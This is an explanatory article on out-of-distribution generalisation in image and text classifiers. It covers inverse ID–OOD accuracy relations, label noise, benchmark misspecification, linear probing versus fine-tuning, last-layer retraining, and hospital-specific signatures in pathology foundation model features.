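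With a spread like that, the ID score is little help in choosing which model to install. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found that models with higher ID accuracy can even do worse under shift. They froze ten networks trained on the tumour slides and fitted new linear read-outs on each one's features for one to ten passes through the data. For most of the networks, training the read-out longer raised ID accuracy slightly and lowered accuracy at the new hospital.

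These read-outs varied little in ID accuracy, so the team also trained sets of 24 read-outs together with a penalty for relying on the same features, which produced much more varied models. On some of the networks, OOD accuracy rose with ID accuracy and then fell, so the read-out that did best at the new hospital was not the one with the highest ID accuracy.

Teney and colleagues think earlier studies missed such trade-offs because of how they chose their models. When they kept only the ordinary read-outs trained for ten passes and plotted all ten networks together, the downward trends disappeared and the points formed a vertical band, because differences between the networks hid the trend within each one. Selecting models by ID accuracy has a similar effect. Lynch and colleagues, who made the computer-generated dog pictures, found no correlation between ID and OOD accuracy, but they had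 tuned every method to 98% or 99% ID accuracy, which left too little variation in ID accuracy to show a correlation.

Teney and colleagues looked at five more datasets and found inverse relations between ID and OOD accuracy, some of them weak, in four. On Waterbirds and on a collection of research papers from different years, stopping training when ID accuracy was highest did not give the best OOD accuracy. This is unsurprising for Waterbirds, whose makers built it around a misleading background. Teney and colleagues say that it is hard to estimate how common inverse relations are, and they recommend tracking accuracy on several distributions during development. They also point out that a trade-off among one set of models need not hold for others, since methods that use extra knowledge about the tumour task beat all their models on both ID and OOD accuracy.

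### How label noise can reverse the line

Wrong labels in the training data can also produce an inverse relation between ID and OOD accuracy. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained networks to sort handwritten digits into "less than 5" and "5 or more". They coloured the digits so that colour partly predicted the label, flipped some of the labels at random, and trained until the networks fitted every training example, including the mislabelled ones. In the OOD test set, colour was less predictive and the labels were correct. Models with higher ID accuracy also had higher OOD accuracy when few labels were flipped, but lower OOD accuracy when many were.

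They repeated this with more than 400 networks on satellite images in which the region partly predicted the label. The relation was again positive with clean labels and negative with noisy ones, as long as the networks fitted the noisy labels perfectly. When early stopping, stronger regularisation or smaller network size prevented a perfect fit, the relation stayed positive but was weaker. The noise level was 50%, far higher than most developers would accept, so the experiment is better evidence of how a reversal can happen than of how often it does.

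To fit a wrong label, a model has to use some detail that sets that example apart from correctly labelled ones. These details, called nuisance features, have nothing to do with the class. They may do little harm on data from the same source, but a shift can move many of them at once. Suppose a linear classifier gives each nuisance feature a weight of 1, and the shift moves each one by an average of 0.5 towards the wrong class. A prediction that was right by a margin of 10 will then usually become wrong if the classifier uses more than 20 of these features. If each movement also varies independently with a standard deviation of 1, then by a theorem of Sanyal and colleagues, the chance of an error is at least 12% with 25 such features and at least 89% with 50.

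More training data can lower OOD accuracy when some labels are wrong. If 5% of labels are wrong, a training set ten times as large contains ten times as many wrong labels, and a classifier that fits them may rely more on nuisance features. In a simulation with noisy labels, Sanyal and colleagues found that ID accuracy rose with the size of the training set while OOD accuracy fell.

### Benchmarks that cannot reveal a shortcut

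Standard benchmarks rarely show an inverse relation between test accuracy and accuracy under shift. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that this is because most of these benchmarks don't contain the kind of shift that would produce one. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, an earlier paper from the same group, says that for a test to be valid, the spurious correlations in the new data must be reversed or sufficiently weaker relative to the noise. A benchmark that meets this condition doesn't show a strong positive correlation between the two accuracies.

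In the two-feature example, a shift can weaken the spurious correlation without changing which classifier is more accurate. Suppose the spurious feature is right 95% of the time in training and 85% at a new source, while the core feature stays at 80%. On a benchmark built from that source, a classifier that relies on the spurious feature would lose ten percentage points but still beat one that relies on the core feature. The ranking would reverse only at a source where the spurious feature is right less than 80% of the time.

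Salaudeen and colleagues audited leading datasets and found that most showed accuracy on the line, so they consider those datasets misspecified for testing robustness to spurious correlations. To find better ones, they suggest looking for events that change many correlations at once, such as a pandemic. According to Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), they also recommend that researchers prefer benchmarks that don't show accuracy on the line and avoid averaging results across datasets.

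"Misspecified" here means unsuited to one purpose. A benchmark on which accuracy under shift rises linearly with test accuracy can still measure how much accuracy falls when the hospital or camera really changes. If a shortcut keeps working at the new hospital, the model that uses it is more accurate there. The audit also doesn't establish how common harmful reversals are outside benchmarks. Few existing datasets contain one, but such cases may be rare, or the people who built the datasets may have missed them.

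### Searching for subsets where better models do worse

A line over a whole test set could also hide a reversal within part of it. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked for such parts with a method called OODSelect, which works as follows:

1. Train many models on the ID data (between 710 and 4,200 for each dataset) and record each one's ID accuracy on the probit scale.
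2. Run every model on every OOD example, and record a 1 for each correct answer and a 0 for each wrong one.
3. Choose a number S, and look for the S examples on which the models' accuracy has the lowest possible correlation with their ID accuracy.
4. Calculate the correlation on those examples again, using models that played no part in the search.

The correlation runs from −1, when higher ID accuracy always goes with proportionally lower accuracy on the chosen examples, to 1, when the two rise together. There are far too many subsets to try them all, so the search gives each example a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights gradually to minimise

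correlation(ID accuracy, weighted OOD accuracy) + λ · (S − sum of weights)²

The second part is a penalty that keeps the total weight close to S, and λ sets how strict it is. By the end most weights are close to 0 or 1. The table gives the largest subset that the team found for each dataset with a correlation of −0.3 or lower:

| Dataset | OOD examples | Largest subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
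| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Online comments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Tumour slides, one hospital | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| Objects in photographs from different collections | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Tumour slides, another hospital | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Camera-trap photographs | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| Objects in sketches | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

For the chest X-rays, the team trained 1,800 models on four public collections to detect any abnormal finding, then tested them on a fifth collection. The correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy was 0.86 over all 71,433 new images, but −0.60 over the selected 55,000.

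Both figures can be true because a large difference in accuracy on the remaining 16,433 images can outweigh a small, opposite difference on the selected ones. Suppose one model is right on 70% of the selected images and 40% of the others, and a model with higher ID accuracy is right on 68% and 60%. The second model has higher overall accuracy, 66% against 63%, even though it is slightly less accurate on more than three quarters of the patients.

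However, a correlation doesn't measure how much accuracy those patients lose. Marzyeh Ghassemi, the team's senior author, says in *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* (Jarvis, 2026) that the best model on average could be the worst for 6% to 75% of the new data. A correlation of −0.60 is a weaker claim than hers, since it describes a tendency with many exceptions.

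The share of images in a subset can also exaggerate the problem. An image that every model classifies correctly adds the same amount to every model's score, so it has almost no effect on the correlation. The search can still include such images, and a larger S makes this more likely. If all the models were right on 45,000 of the 55,000 X-rays, the negative correlation would come entirely from the other 10,000.

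### Does a searched-for subset prove anything?

The team calculated the final correlations on models that the search had not used, because a search through thousands of examples can find almost any pattern. Even if the models' errors were random, some images would happen to be ones that the better models got wrong, but such coincidences would not recur in other models.

Those models could still share errors with the ones in the search, since many have similar designs. So the team ran the search on some families of networks and tested the result on others, such as ResNets and vision transformers. The negative correlation on the chest X-rays weakened but remained. It also appeared when they compared only the models' ranks, so a few extreme models weren't responsible for it.

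Random subsets of the same size as the selected ones kept the strong positive correlation of the full data. Equally large subsets of the images that models most often misclassified had correlations that were near zero and rarely negative, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the reversal. The search also worked better on some data than on others. In the sketches, the correlation was already about zero for a subset of 60% of the images, and it was clearly positive for larger subsets.

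A change in class proportions is unlikely to explain this result, since 39% of the selected X-rays had no finding, compared with 38% of the full set. Class proportions would matter if more accurate models also reported abnormal findings more often, because those models would then do worse on any subset made up mostly of healthy patients.

These checks make chance an unlikely explanation, but they don't identify the features that mislead the models. In the camera-trap data, the selected pictures included partly hidden bobcats and infrared shots, while the pictures left out showed bobcats in the middle of the frame in daylight. For the X-rays, the selected patients differed from the rest in sex, race and some medical conditions. Language and vision models asked to describe the differences gave inconsistent results. The tumour slides have too little recorded information to show what the selected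 patches have in common.

For vision-language models, which learn from pictures paired with text, accuracy on the ID data and on the selected examples instead rose together. The team used these models zero-shot, without training them on any of the datasets. The weakest correlation for each dataset was still strongly positive: 0.62 for the photographs from different collections, 0.78 for the sketches, 0.84 for the camera traps, 0.94 for the chest X-rays and 1.00 for the tumour slides.

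This helps to rule out wrong labels as the explanation for the negative correlations. If most of the selected images had wrong labels, better models would be marked wrong more often whatever data they had learned from, so the better vision-language models should also have done worse on them. The reversal seems to depend on training with the ID data, as one would expect if the models had learned shortcuts from it.

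This doesn't mean that vision-language models are robust to spurious correlations. Salaudeen and colleagues point out that both the ID data and the selected examples are out-of-distribution for a model trained on neither, so there is no reason for higher accuracy on one to lower its accuracy on the other. Both sets may instead be in-distribution, because many of these datasets are public and the models may have seen all of the images in training. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a general problem with training sets collected from the web, which cover so many domains that a test domain may no longer be new to the model.

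## Does a shallow classifier on learned features generalise better?

Salaudeen and colleagues found their reversals in models trained on the ID data, but not in vision-language models that hadn't been. A developer can limit what a classifier learns from the ID data by freezing a pretrained feature extractor and fitting only a simple read-out. The experiments indicate that freezing tends to help when the pretrained features already suit the new data, and can do harm when they don't. This is a narrower claim than people often make, which is that such a classifier is more reliable because it has few parameters or, for a support vector machine (SVM), a wide margin.

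### The pipeline and its history

1. Train a network on a large dataset, or download one that somebody else has trained.
2. Freeze it, so that its parameters no longer change.
3. Run every training input through it once and store the output of a chosen layer, usually the last one before the network's own read-out. For a ResNet-50, that gives 2,048 numbers per image.
4. Rescale the features, typically so that each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over the training set. If there are too many, reduce them, for example with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which the features vary most.
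5. Fit a logistic regression, an SVM or a tree ensemble such as a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees.

The third step takes most of the computing time, after which the developer can try many read-outs on the stored features in minutes. The fourth step can cause errors on new data, because its scaling constants come from the training data. Suppose a feature has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1 at the training hospitals, and a new scanner raises it by 2 for every patient. The rescaled feature then averages 2 instead of 0. A logistic regression with a weight of 1.5 on that feature adds 3 to every patient's log-odds, which turns a predicted probability of 50% into 95%. A tree ensemble's output stops changing once the feature passes the last learned cut-off, but the patients are still on the wrong side of it.

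By 2014, several teams had fitted simple classifiers to features from convolutional networks. In *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks as Generic Feature Extractors*, Hertel, Barth and colleagues (2017) trained a network on ImageNet, kept its convolutional layers and retrained only the classification layers on other datasets. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, this gave 67.7% accuracy, compared with 63.7% for the same network trained entirely on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, it was slightly less accurate than full training, at 89.1% compared with 90.0%.

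In *Deep Features For Training Support Vector Machines*, Nanni, Ghidoni and Brahnam (2021) took features from several layers of a network, reduced any layer with more than 5,000 features, trained a separate SVM on each layer and added up the scores. On twelve collections of biomedical images, an ordinary ResNet-50 averaged 85.5% accuracy and the SVMs with PCA averaged 93.3%. Much of that gain may come from combining many classifiers, since 15 ordinary ResNet-50s together averaged 91.9%. The SVMs also did better when the network was first fine-tuned on each collection. For one late layer, accuracy was 91.2% with fine-tuning and 87.9% without.

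These scores come from cross-validation, which splits one collection into parts and tests on each part in turn. They measure in-distribution accuracy, so an eight-point gain is not evidence of higher accuracy on images from another laboratory.

Today the extractor is often a foundation model, a large network pretrained on broad data for reuse in many tasks. Examples are DINOv2 and the vision-language model CLIP. The 2025 review *Adaptation of Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* describes linear probing as the simplest way to adapt such a model, the one that takes the least computation, and a common test of its features. It warns that good probe scores on tidy benchmarks may overstate how robust the frozen features are.

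### What a wide margin controls

The margin that an SVM maximises is the distance in feature space between the decision boundary and the nearest training examples. Learning theory gives a reason to want a wide one. Up to a constant factor and a small allowance for bad luck in sampling, a linear read-out satisfies

error on new examples ≤ share of training examples within γ of the boundary or on its wrong side + R / (γ√n)

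where γ is the margin, R is the length of the longest feature vector and n is the number of training examples. With R = 10, γ = 1 and n = 10,000, the last term is 0.10, whether there are 20 features or 20,000. Bounds based on the number of parameters work similarly, with a term that shrinks roughly as √(d/n) for d features.

Both bounds assume that the new examples come from the same distribution as the training examples and pass through the same fixed extractor. They limit only sampling error, and a classifier can fail at a new hospital for other reasons. In the bound by Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, a simpler read-out can reduce the divergence term, because fewer pairs of classifiers can disagree. But it can also raise λ, because a smaller set may contain no classifier that works in both domains.

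Training fewer parameters doesn't always help with small samples either. *Infra-Bench CLS* (2026) tested foundation models on recognising infrastructure in satellite images. When the training data was cut to 30%, linear probes kept more of their performance than a supervised baseline did, but fine-tuned foundation models, with far more trained parameters, kept even more.

A wide margin protects against small shifts, because a prediction cannot change if the input's features move by less than their distance to the boundary. But shifts can be larger than that, and the margin may be wide because of a spurious cue. Suppose a core feature is +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and a spurious feature is +3 and −3. An SVM picks the widest-margin boundary, which weights the two features in the ratio 1 to 3 and has a margin of √10, or about 3.2, compared with 1 for a boundary that uses only the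 core feature. If the spurious feature then reverses, the score of an example in the positive class goes from 1 + 9 = 10 to 1 − 9 = −8, and the SVM gets every example in both classes wrong.

Adding some exceptions to the training data may not prevent this, because of what *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2020) calls geometric skew. An SVM that separates its training data finds the shortest weight vector that gives every example a score of at least 1 on the correct side, and its margin is 1 divided by that vector's length. On handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, fitting more examples required a longer weight vector, so fitting a few exceptions takes a much shorter one than fitting the whole training set.

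For example, suppose the core features need weights of length 10 to fit all 1,000 training examples, but only length 2 to fit the 50 exceptions to a spurious correlation. The SVM can give the spurious feature (+1 or −1) a weight of 1, which alone gives the other 950 examples a score of 1. It can then double the length-2 core weights to length 4, so that the exceptions score 2 − 1 = 1. If the core weights don't lower the score of any of the other 950, this classifier fits all 1,000 examples with a total length of √(4² + 1²), or about 4.1. Its margin is 0.24, compared with 0.10 for the classifier that ignores the spurious feature.

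Switching to logistic regression changes little in principle, because gradient descent moves its boundary towards the SVM's if the classes are separable and there is no regularisation. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) found that this happens extremely slowly in practice, and that the smallest margin on the training data was a poor guide to accuracy on each group.

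### Why fine-tuning can distort good features

Kumar and colleagues gave a better argument for freezing by showing how fine-tuning can damage good features. Suppose each input consists of two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and the right output is 2x₁ + 2x₂. A pretrained extractor computes the single feature x₁ + x₂, and the read-out multiplies it by a number v, so v = 2 gives the right output for every input. In the training data, x₂ is always 0.

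A linear probe learns v = 2 and gives the right output for every x₂. Fine-tuning starts from an untrained read-out, say v = 0, and adjusts v and the extractor together. Since x₂ is always 0 in training, no update changes the extractor's weight on it. Training in very small steps gives the feature 1.6x₁ + x₂ and v = 1.25, so the output is 2x₁ + 1.25x₂, which is correct on the training data but wrong whenever x₂ isn't 0.

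They call this feature distortion. They proved that it occurs in two-layer linear networks that predict a number, if the pretrained features are good and the new inputs vary in directions that the training data don't cover. The OOD error of fine-tuning then stays above a fixed positive level throughout training, so stopping early doesn't solve the problem. As the pretrained features approach perfection, the OOD error of a linear probe becomes negligible by comparison. On ID data, fine-tuning has the lower error because it can correct flaws in the features, which a probe can't do.

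The remedy is to fit a linear probe first and then fine-tune the whole network from there, known as LP-FT. In the example, v starts at 2, the training error is already zero, and nothing moves. Kumar and colleagues compared the three methods on ten shifts, with these average accuracies:

| | ID | OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probe | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| LP-FT | 85.7% | 68.9% |

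Linear probing beat fine-tuning on eight of the ten shifts, but its average lead of seven points comes mostly from three of them. On DomainNet, where the models were trained on sketches and tested on photographs, clip art and paintings, the probe scored 79.7% and fine-tuning 55.5%. On ImageNet-R, which shows ImageNet classes as art and cartoons, the scores were 70.6% and 52.4%. On ImageNet-A, which consists of photographs that a network had misclassified, the scores were 45.7% and 27.8%. Over the other seven shifts, the probe's average lead was only a little over one point.

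Fine-tuning was more accurate than the shallow classifier on the two rebuilt test sets, where the shift is small. It scored 92.3% against 82.7% on CIFAR-10.1, and 71.5% against 69.7% on ImageNetV2. It could also do better when the pretrained features were of lower quality. On DomainNet, fine-tuning did worse even on in-distribution data, perhaps because the training set has only about 20,000 images, so feature distortion may not fully explain the 24-point gap under shift.

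The team also measured how far fine-tuning moved the features on a dataset of animal photographs. The features of ID images moved about 13% further than those of OOD images. This fits the theory, though the difference is small. LP-FT moved both sets of features about a twentieth as far as fine-tuning did.

A similar pattern appears in federated learning, where many sites train a shared model without pooling their data and each site then adapts its own copy. *A Closer Look at Personalized Fine-Tuning in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2025) reports that full fine-tuning distorted the shared features and lowered accuracy across all the sites' data, while LP-FT distorted them less and kept that accuracy stable. But LP-FT still needs enough labelled examples. According to *Exploiting Layer Normalization Fine-tuning in Visual Transformer Foundation Models for Classification* (2025), fine-tuning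 a whole model on a small target dataset often makes it worse, even after a linear probe.

### Retraining the last layer

A linear probe doesn't protect against a spurious correlation in the data used to fit it. If the features contain both the bird and the background, and the background predicts the label, the probe will use the background too. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, therefore changed the data for the read-out. Their method, deep feature reweighting, works as follows:

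1. Train the whole network on all the training data with ERM.
2. Discard its read-out and freeze the rest.
3. Take held-out examples with group labels, which for Waterbirds means bird type and background. Keep all the examples in the smallest group and a random selection of the same size from each of the others.
4. Fit a logistic regression to the frozen features of these examples, with a penalty that pushes the weights of unhelpful features to zero.
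5. Repeat the last two steps ten times with different random selections, and average the weights.

The earlier two-feature example shows why balancing works. In balanced data, the spurious feature agrees with the label half the time, so its log-odds are ln(0.5 / 0.5) = 0 and the read-out ignores it. The developer pays for the robustness with ID accuracy, which falls from 95% to 80%. The same trade appears on the four benchmarks that Kirichenko and colleagues used, where the average is weighted by each group's share of the training data:

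| Task (spurious feature) | Worst group, before → after | Average, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% → 92.9% | 98.1% → 94.2% |
| Blond hair in celebrity photographs (gender) | 46.9% → 88.3% | 95.3% → 91.3% |
| Whether one sentence contradicts or follows from another (negation words) | 65.9% → 74.7% | 82.8% → 82.1% |
| Toxicity of online comments (mentions of demographic groups) | 55.6% → 70.1% | 92.1% → 87.2% |

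The baseline figure for Waterbirds is well above the 60% that ordinary training reached when the dataset was new, so two papers' results can differ partly because their baselines differ.

Retraining can work only if the features contain the core information, as they do on Waterbirds. A network with ordinary training scored 73.8% on the worst group, but 93.7% when Kirichenko and colleagues replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey. They also revisited the stacked images that Shah and colleagues used to demonstrate simplicity bias. When the simple half predicted the label in 95% or 99% of training images, a new read-out could predict the label from the complex half almost as well as a network trained on that half alone. When the simple half always predicted the label, the read-out still worked well if the complex half was a digit or a piece of clothing, but not if it was a car or truck.

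A new read-out also helps with some shifts much more than with others. Kirichenko and colleagues took a network trained on ImageNet and refitted its last layer on ImageNet photographs together with versions redrawn in the style of paintings. For comparison, they give the scores of a whole network trained on the same mixture:

| | ImageNet | Art and cartoons (ImageNet-R) | Noise, blur and similar (ImageNet-C) |
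|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 76.0% | 23.8% | 39.8% |
| New last layer only | 74.5% | 27.2% | 40.7% |
| Whole network trained on the mixture | 74.6% | 27.6% | 45.7% |

On art and cartoons, the new last layer gained nearly as much as full training, but on noisy and blurred images it gained only 0.9 points, compared with 5.9 for full training. Presumably the original features already captured shapes well enough for drawings, while noise damaged the features.

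The need for group labels is the main practical obstacle. Some earlier work had found that retraining on held-out data with the same imbalance as the training set also helped, which looked like an improvement that needed no group labels. Hill and colleagues first suspected that the improvement came from logistic regression finding a wide-margin boundary, but their experiments didn't support this. Retraining gave no improvement when the held-out data had the same group balance as the training data, and large improvements when the balance was better.

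Methods that seem not to need group labels achieve some of this balance indirectly. Automatic feature reweighting gives each held-out example a weight proportional to exp(−γp), where p is the probability that the original network assigned to the correct class and γ is a setting (unrelated to the margin). With γ = 4, an example with p = 0.10 gets about 30 times the weight of one with p = 0.95. Waterbirds on land tend to have low p, so they gain influence. Mislabelled examples do too, which could worsen the effect of label noise.

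### Better features or better weights?

Last-layer retraining can also be used to compare feature extractors, because it gives each one a similarly good final layer. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) applied it to networks trained with ERM and with group DRO, which uses group labels to reduce the loss on the worst group. On Waterbirds, retraining changed worst-group accuracy from 68.8% to 91.1% for ERM and from 90.6% to 90% for group DRO. Results on five other datasets were similar, with no robust training method more than one or two points ahead of ERM after retraining. The benefit of group DRO on these tasks therefore came mostly from better weights in the last layer.

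Architecture and pretraining had a much larger effect on the features. Izmailov and colleagues also found that, on three of the four image datasets, networks with higher ID accuracy had higher worst-group accuracy after the last layer was retrained. So it can make sense to choose an extractor by its ID accuracy, even if its original last layer relies on the background. The exception was the fourth dataset, a set of chest X-rays, where retraining the last layer rarely helped.

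Waterbirds is a weak test of what a network learns from the training data. A ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, with a new read-out but no other training on Waterbirds, reached 88.2% accuracy on the worst group, against 92.9% after fine-tuning. ConvNeXt, a larger network pretrained on ImageNet's full set of about 22,000 classes, scored 94% without fine-tuning and 94.3% with it. Those classes include many of the same kinds of bird as Waterbirds. On the satellite images and X-rays, which look very different from ImageNet's images, training on the task improved every network's features.

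### Reading out from earlier layers

The last layers of a network can discard details that its original task didn't need but that may be useful after a shift. Uselis and Oh (2025), in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization*, fitted a linear read-out to each layer of frozen networks. When they fitted it on plenty of labelled OOD examples, the best intermediate layer of a ResNet beat the last one by 16.8 points on digits with misleading colours, 6.3 on corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures and 1.6 on corrupted CIFAR-100 pictures. For vision transformers, the differences were 1.1, 1.3 and −0.2 points.

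Earlier layers could also help when the read-out was fitted only on ID data, by 20 points on the celebrity photographs. But Uselis and Oh still used labelled OOD examples to choose the best layer. A developer with no data from the new hospital couldn't choose a layer this way.

De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Trajectories Matters*, avoid this problem by using only source data for every choice. They record a frozen network's features z₁, z₂, … after each block of layers and calculate the updates u_l = z_{l+1} − z_l. They fit a linear probe to each update, combine the most useful ones into a weighted average, and mix the result with an ordinary probe on the final features:

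p = (1 − α) · p_final + α · p_updates

On twelve datasets without a distribution shift, this improved accuracy in 71 of 72 combinations of dataset and network, by 4.4 points on average. The gains were largest on tasks that require fine distinctions, such as between car models (9.8 points). Among the networks, CLIP gained the least (1.4 points on average).

Gains under shift were smaller and less even. To check that the benefit didn't come just from averaging more probes, De la Jara and colleagues compared the method with a control that averaged two probes on the final features. On PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, they held out each style in turn, and the method beat the control by 3.0 points on average. On Office-Home, a similar test with everyday objects, it did so by only 0.65 points. With CLIP, the method did no better than the control on PACS (−0.03)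 and slightly worse on Office-Home (−0.34). On corrupted CIFAR-100 pictures, the method helped in 169 of 180 conditions, and the failures were mostly on added noise and severe changes of contrast.

The choice of feature extractor mattered more than the extra probes. An ordinary probe on CLIP's final features averaged 95.2% over the four PACS styles, while the best of the other five networks averaged 75.5% even with the extra probes. But CLIP, like other models trained on web data, may have already seen these styles in training.

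### When to freeze the features

Freezing the feature extractor is most useful when it has learned from much broader data than the developer's own, and the developer's data cover only part of what the classifier will be used on. Fine-tuning CLIP on one dataset still often lowers its OOD accuracy, as *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2025) notes, and a line of research aims to keep the fine-tuned model close to the original. On every dataset in *Why Invariance is Not Enough for Biomedical Domain Generalization* (2026), a new method that trains on a biomedical foundation model's frozen features did better than two ways of fine-tuning the model. The method does more than fit a simple classifier, though, so the result supports freezing the features rather than keeping the classifier shallow.

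Freezing the features makes little difference when they already separate the classes in both domains, as with ConvNeXt on Waterbirds. It can't help when two hospitals label the same image differently.

Training only a shallow classifier harms generalisation when the frozen features vary more with the scanner or hospital than with the disease. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) reports that features from Phikon-v2, a foundation model for tissue slides, grouped by medical centre and not by whether the tissue contained cancer that had spread. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, the groups' agreement was 0.46 with the centre and 0.00 with the cancer. After fine-tuning, the features grouped by cancer instead, with an agreement of 0.67. The paper also reports that fine-tuned models took eight of the top ten places on a benchmark of robustness to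 differences between centres.

*Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (2026) shows how much a change in the extractor can matter when the read-out stays equally simple. The experiment used images of white blood cells and a small version of DINOv2. In both columns below, a new linear probe learned from the same source images. The only difference is that, for the second column, the extractor had first been through fine-tuning on labelled images from scanner A. The scores are macro F1:

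| Test images | Frozen original features | Features after fine-tuning on scanner A |
|---|---|---|
| Source used for the probe | 0.987 | 0.982 |
| Scanner A | 0.497 | 0.778 |
| Scanner B | 0.614 | 0.761 |

The improvement on scanner A is partly due to fine-tuning the extractor on its images. The fine-tuning used no images from scanner B, so the gain of 0.15 there suggests that the extractor also learned something more general about blood cells. The score on the source hardly changed, so it didn't reflect either improvement. The frozen foundation models in the same study all had in-domain accuracies between 0.98 and 0.997, a range too narrow to be of much use in predicting which would work on a new scanner.

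## How do classifiers built on pretrained features fare in practice?

Some studies of simple read-outs on learned features keep the read-out fixed and test it on a source that contributed nothing to its training data. Others refit the read-out on labelled examples from the new source, which tests only the features. A developer who wants to install one classifier at many sites without refitting it needs results from a fixed read-out, but papers on transfer often report results from refitted ones.

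### Scanned documents

In *What is the right way to represent document images?*, Csurka, Larlus and colleagues (2016) refitted the classifier on top of the features for each new source. They began with RVL-CDIP, a collection of 400,000 scanned pages in 16 classes, such as letters, invoices and CVs. One method used Fisher vectors, which are hand-designed descriptions of images that need no labels. This method models small image patches as a mixture of bell curves, then records how that mixture would have to change to fit a particular page's patches.

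A linear SVM on Fisher vectors classified 85.1% of RVL-CDIP pages correctly. A hybrid that replaced the SVM with a small neural network trained on the 16 classes reached 89.3%. Two convolutional networks, AlexNet (90.1%) and GoogLeNet (90.7%), were slightly more accurate but took much longer to train.

The team then used the features on other collections without training them further. They averaged the features of each class over half of the new collection, and gave each page in the other half the class with the nearest average. The first column below shows accuracy on RVL-CDIP with each system's own classifier, and the others show accuracy on four of the new collections:

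| Features | RVL-CDIP | Journal page layouts | Patent figures | One customer's documents | Several customers' documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher vector | 85.1% | 61.7% | 72.8% | 85.0% | 90.1% |
| Hybrid, first trained layer | 89.3% | 53.7% | 64.5% | 84.1% | 88.4% |
| AlexNet, last convolutional layer | 90.1% | 65.7% | 75.0% | 93.6% | 91.3% |
| GoogLeNet, intermediate layer | 90.7% | 60.4% | 74.1% | 92.6% | 93.8% |

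The collections have different classes, so only scores within a column are comparable. Training on the 16 classes raised the hybrid's score on RVL-CDIP by four points, but its features scored eight points lower than plain Fisher vectors on journal layouts and patent figures. Presumably the trained layer kept what separates letters from invoices and dropped details that these other tasks need. On a fifth collection, the one most like RVL-CDIP, the hybrid scored 93.1% and plain Fisher vectors 92.9%.

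Csurka and colleagues conclude that Fisher vectors generalise better under a large shift and often give the best results. Their classification scores only partly support this. A compressed version of the Fisher vector was clearly best on patent figures, at 81.3%, but convolutional features matched or beat it on the other five collections.

Taking features from the wrong layer could hurt performance far more than choosing the wrong kind of network. In a search for pages of the same class across several customers' documents, features from AlexNet's last convolutional layer scored 67.7 out of 100, while those from the last layer before the read-out scored 43.8. Uselis and Oh found the same pattern in some newer networks.

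### Hospital signatures in tissue slides

In medical imaging, many studies never test a classifier on data from a second source. Nanni and colleagues, for instance, evaluated their SVM pipelines by cross-validation within each collection. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2019) reviewed 516 studies of all types of AI for diagnosis from medical images, and only 31 (6%) had used external validation.

Pathology has some of the best evidence on frozen features, because researchers can compare many foundation models on slides from several hospitals. De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, used 2,000 small image patches of five cancer types from five medical centres. They fitted one logistic regression to predict the cancer type and another to predict the centre, both on the same frozen features. Cross-validated accuracy was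 83.0% for cancer type and 99.3% for centre with Phikon-v2 features, and 71.3% and 95.6% with UNI features.

A feature can reveal which hospital a patch came from without causing any errors, so de Jong and colleagues also examined the errors. When a nearest-neighbour classifier chose the wrong cancer type, they checked which hospitals the misleading neighbours came from. If the hospital made no difference, one in five would come from the same hospital as the patch. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest misleading neighbours did.

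Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, measured this competition between tissue and hospital for 20 foundation models. For each tile (a small square cut from a slide), they calculated two average distances in feature space:

- d_tissue is the distance to the five nearest tiles with the same tissue type from a different hospital.
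- d_hospital is the distance to the five nearest tiles with a different tissue type from the same hospital.

The tile's margin is then

(d_hospital − d_tissue) / (d_hospital + d_tissue)

If a tile is 0.3 away from matching tissue from another hospital and 0.2 away from different tissue from the same hospital, its margin is −0.2, so the hospital affects the tile's position more than the tissue does. The table shows results for tumour and normal tissue in lymph nodes from two Dutch hospitals. The accuracies come from nearest-neighbour classifiers, and guessing would give 50%.

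| Features | Accuracy, tumour or normal | Accuracy, which hospital | Median margin | Tiles with margin of 0 or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 98.8% | 95.7% | 0.20 | 13% |
| CONCH | 97.1% | 95.4% | 0.20 | 23% |
| UNI | 98.2% | 99.9% | −0.03 | 65% |
| Phikon-v2 | 95.4% | 99.9% | −0.21 | 93% |
| Hibou-L | 97.1% | 100.0% | −0.44 | 99% |
| DINOv2-B (trained on ordinary images) | 91.9% | 91.2% | 0.05 | 35% |

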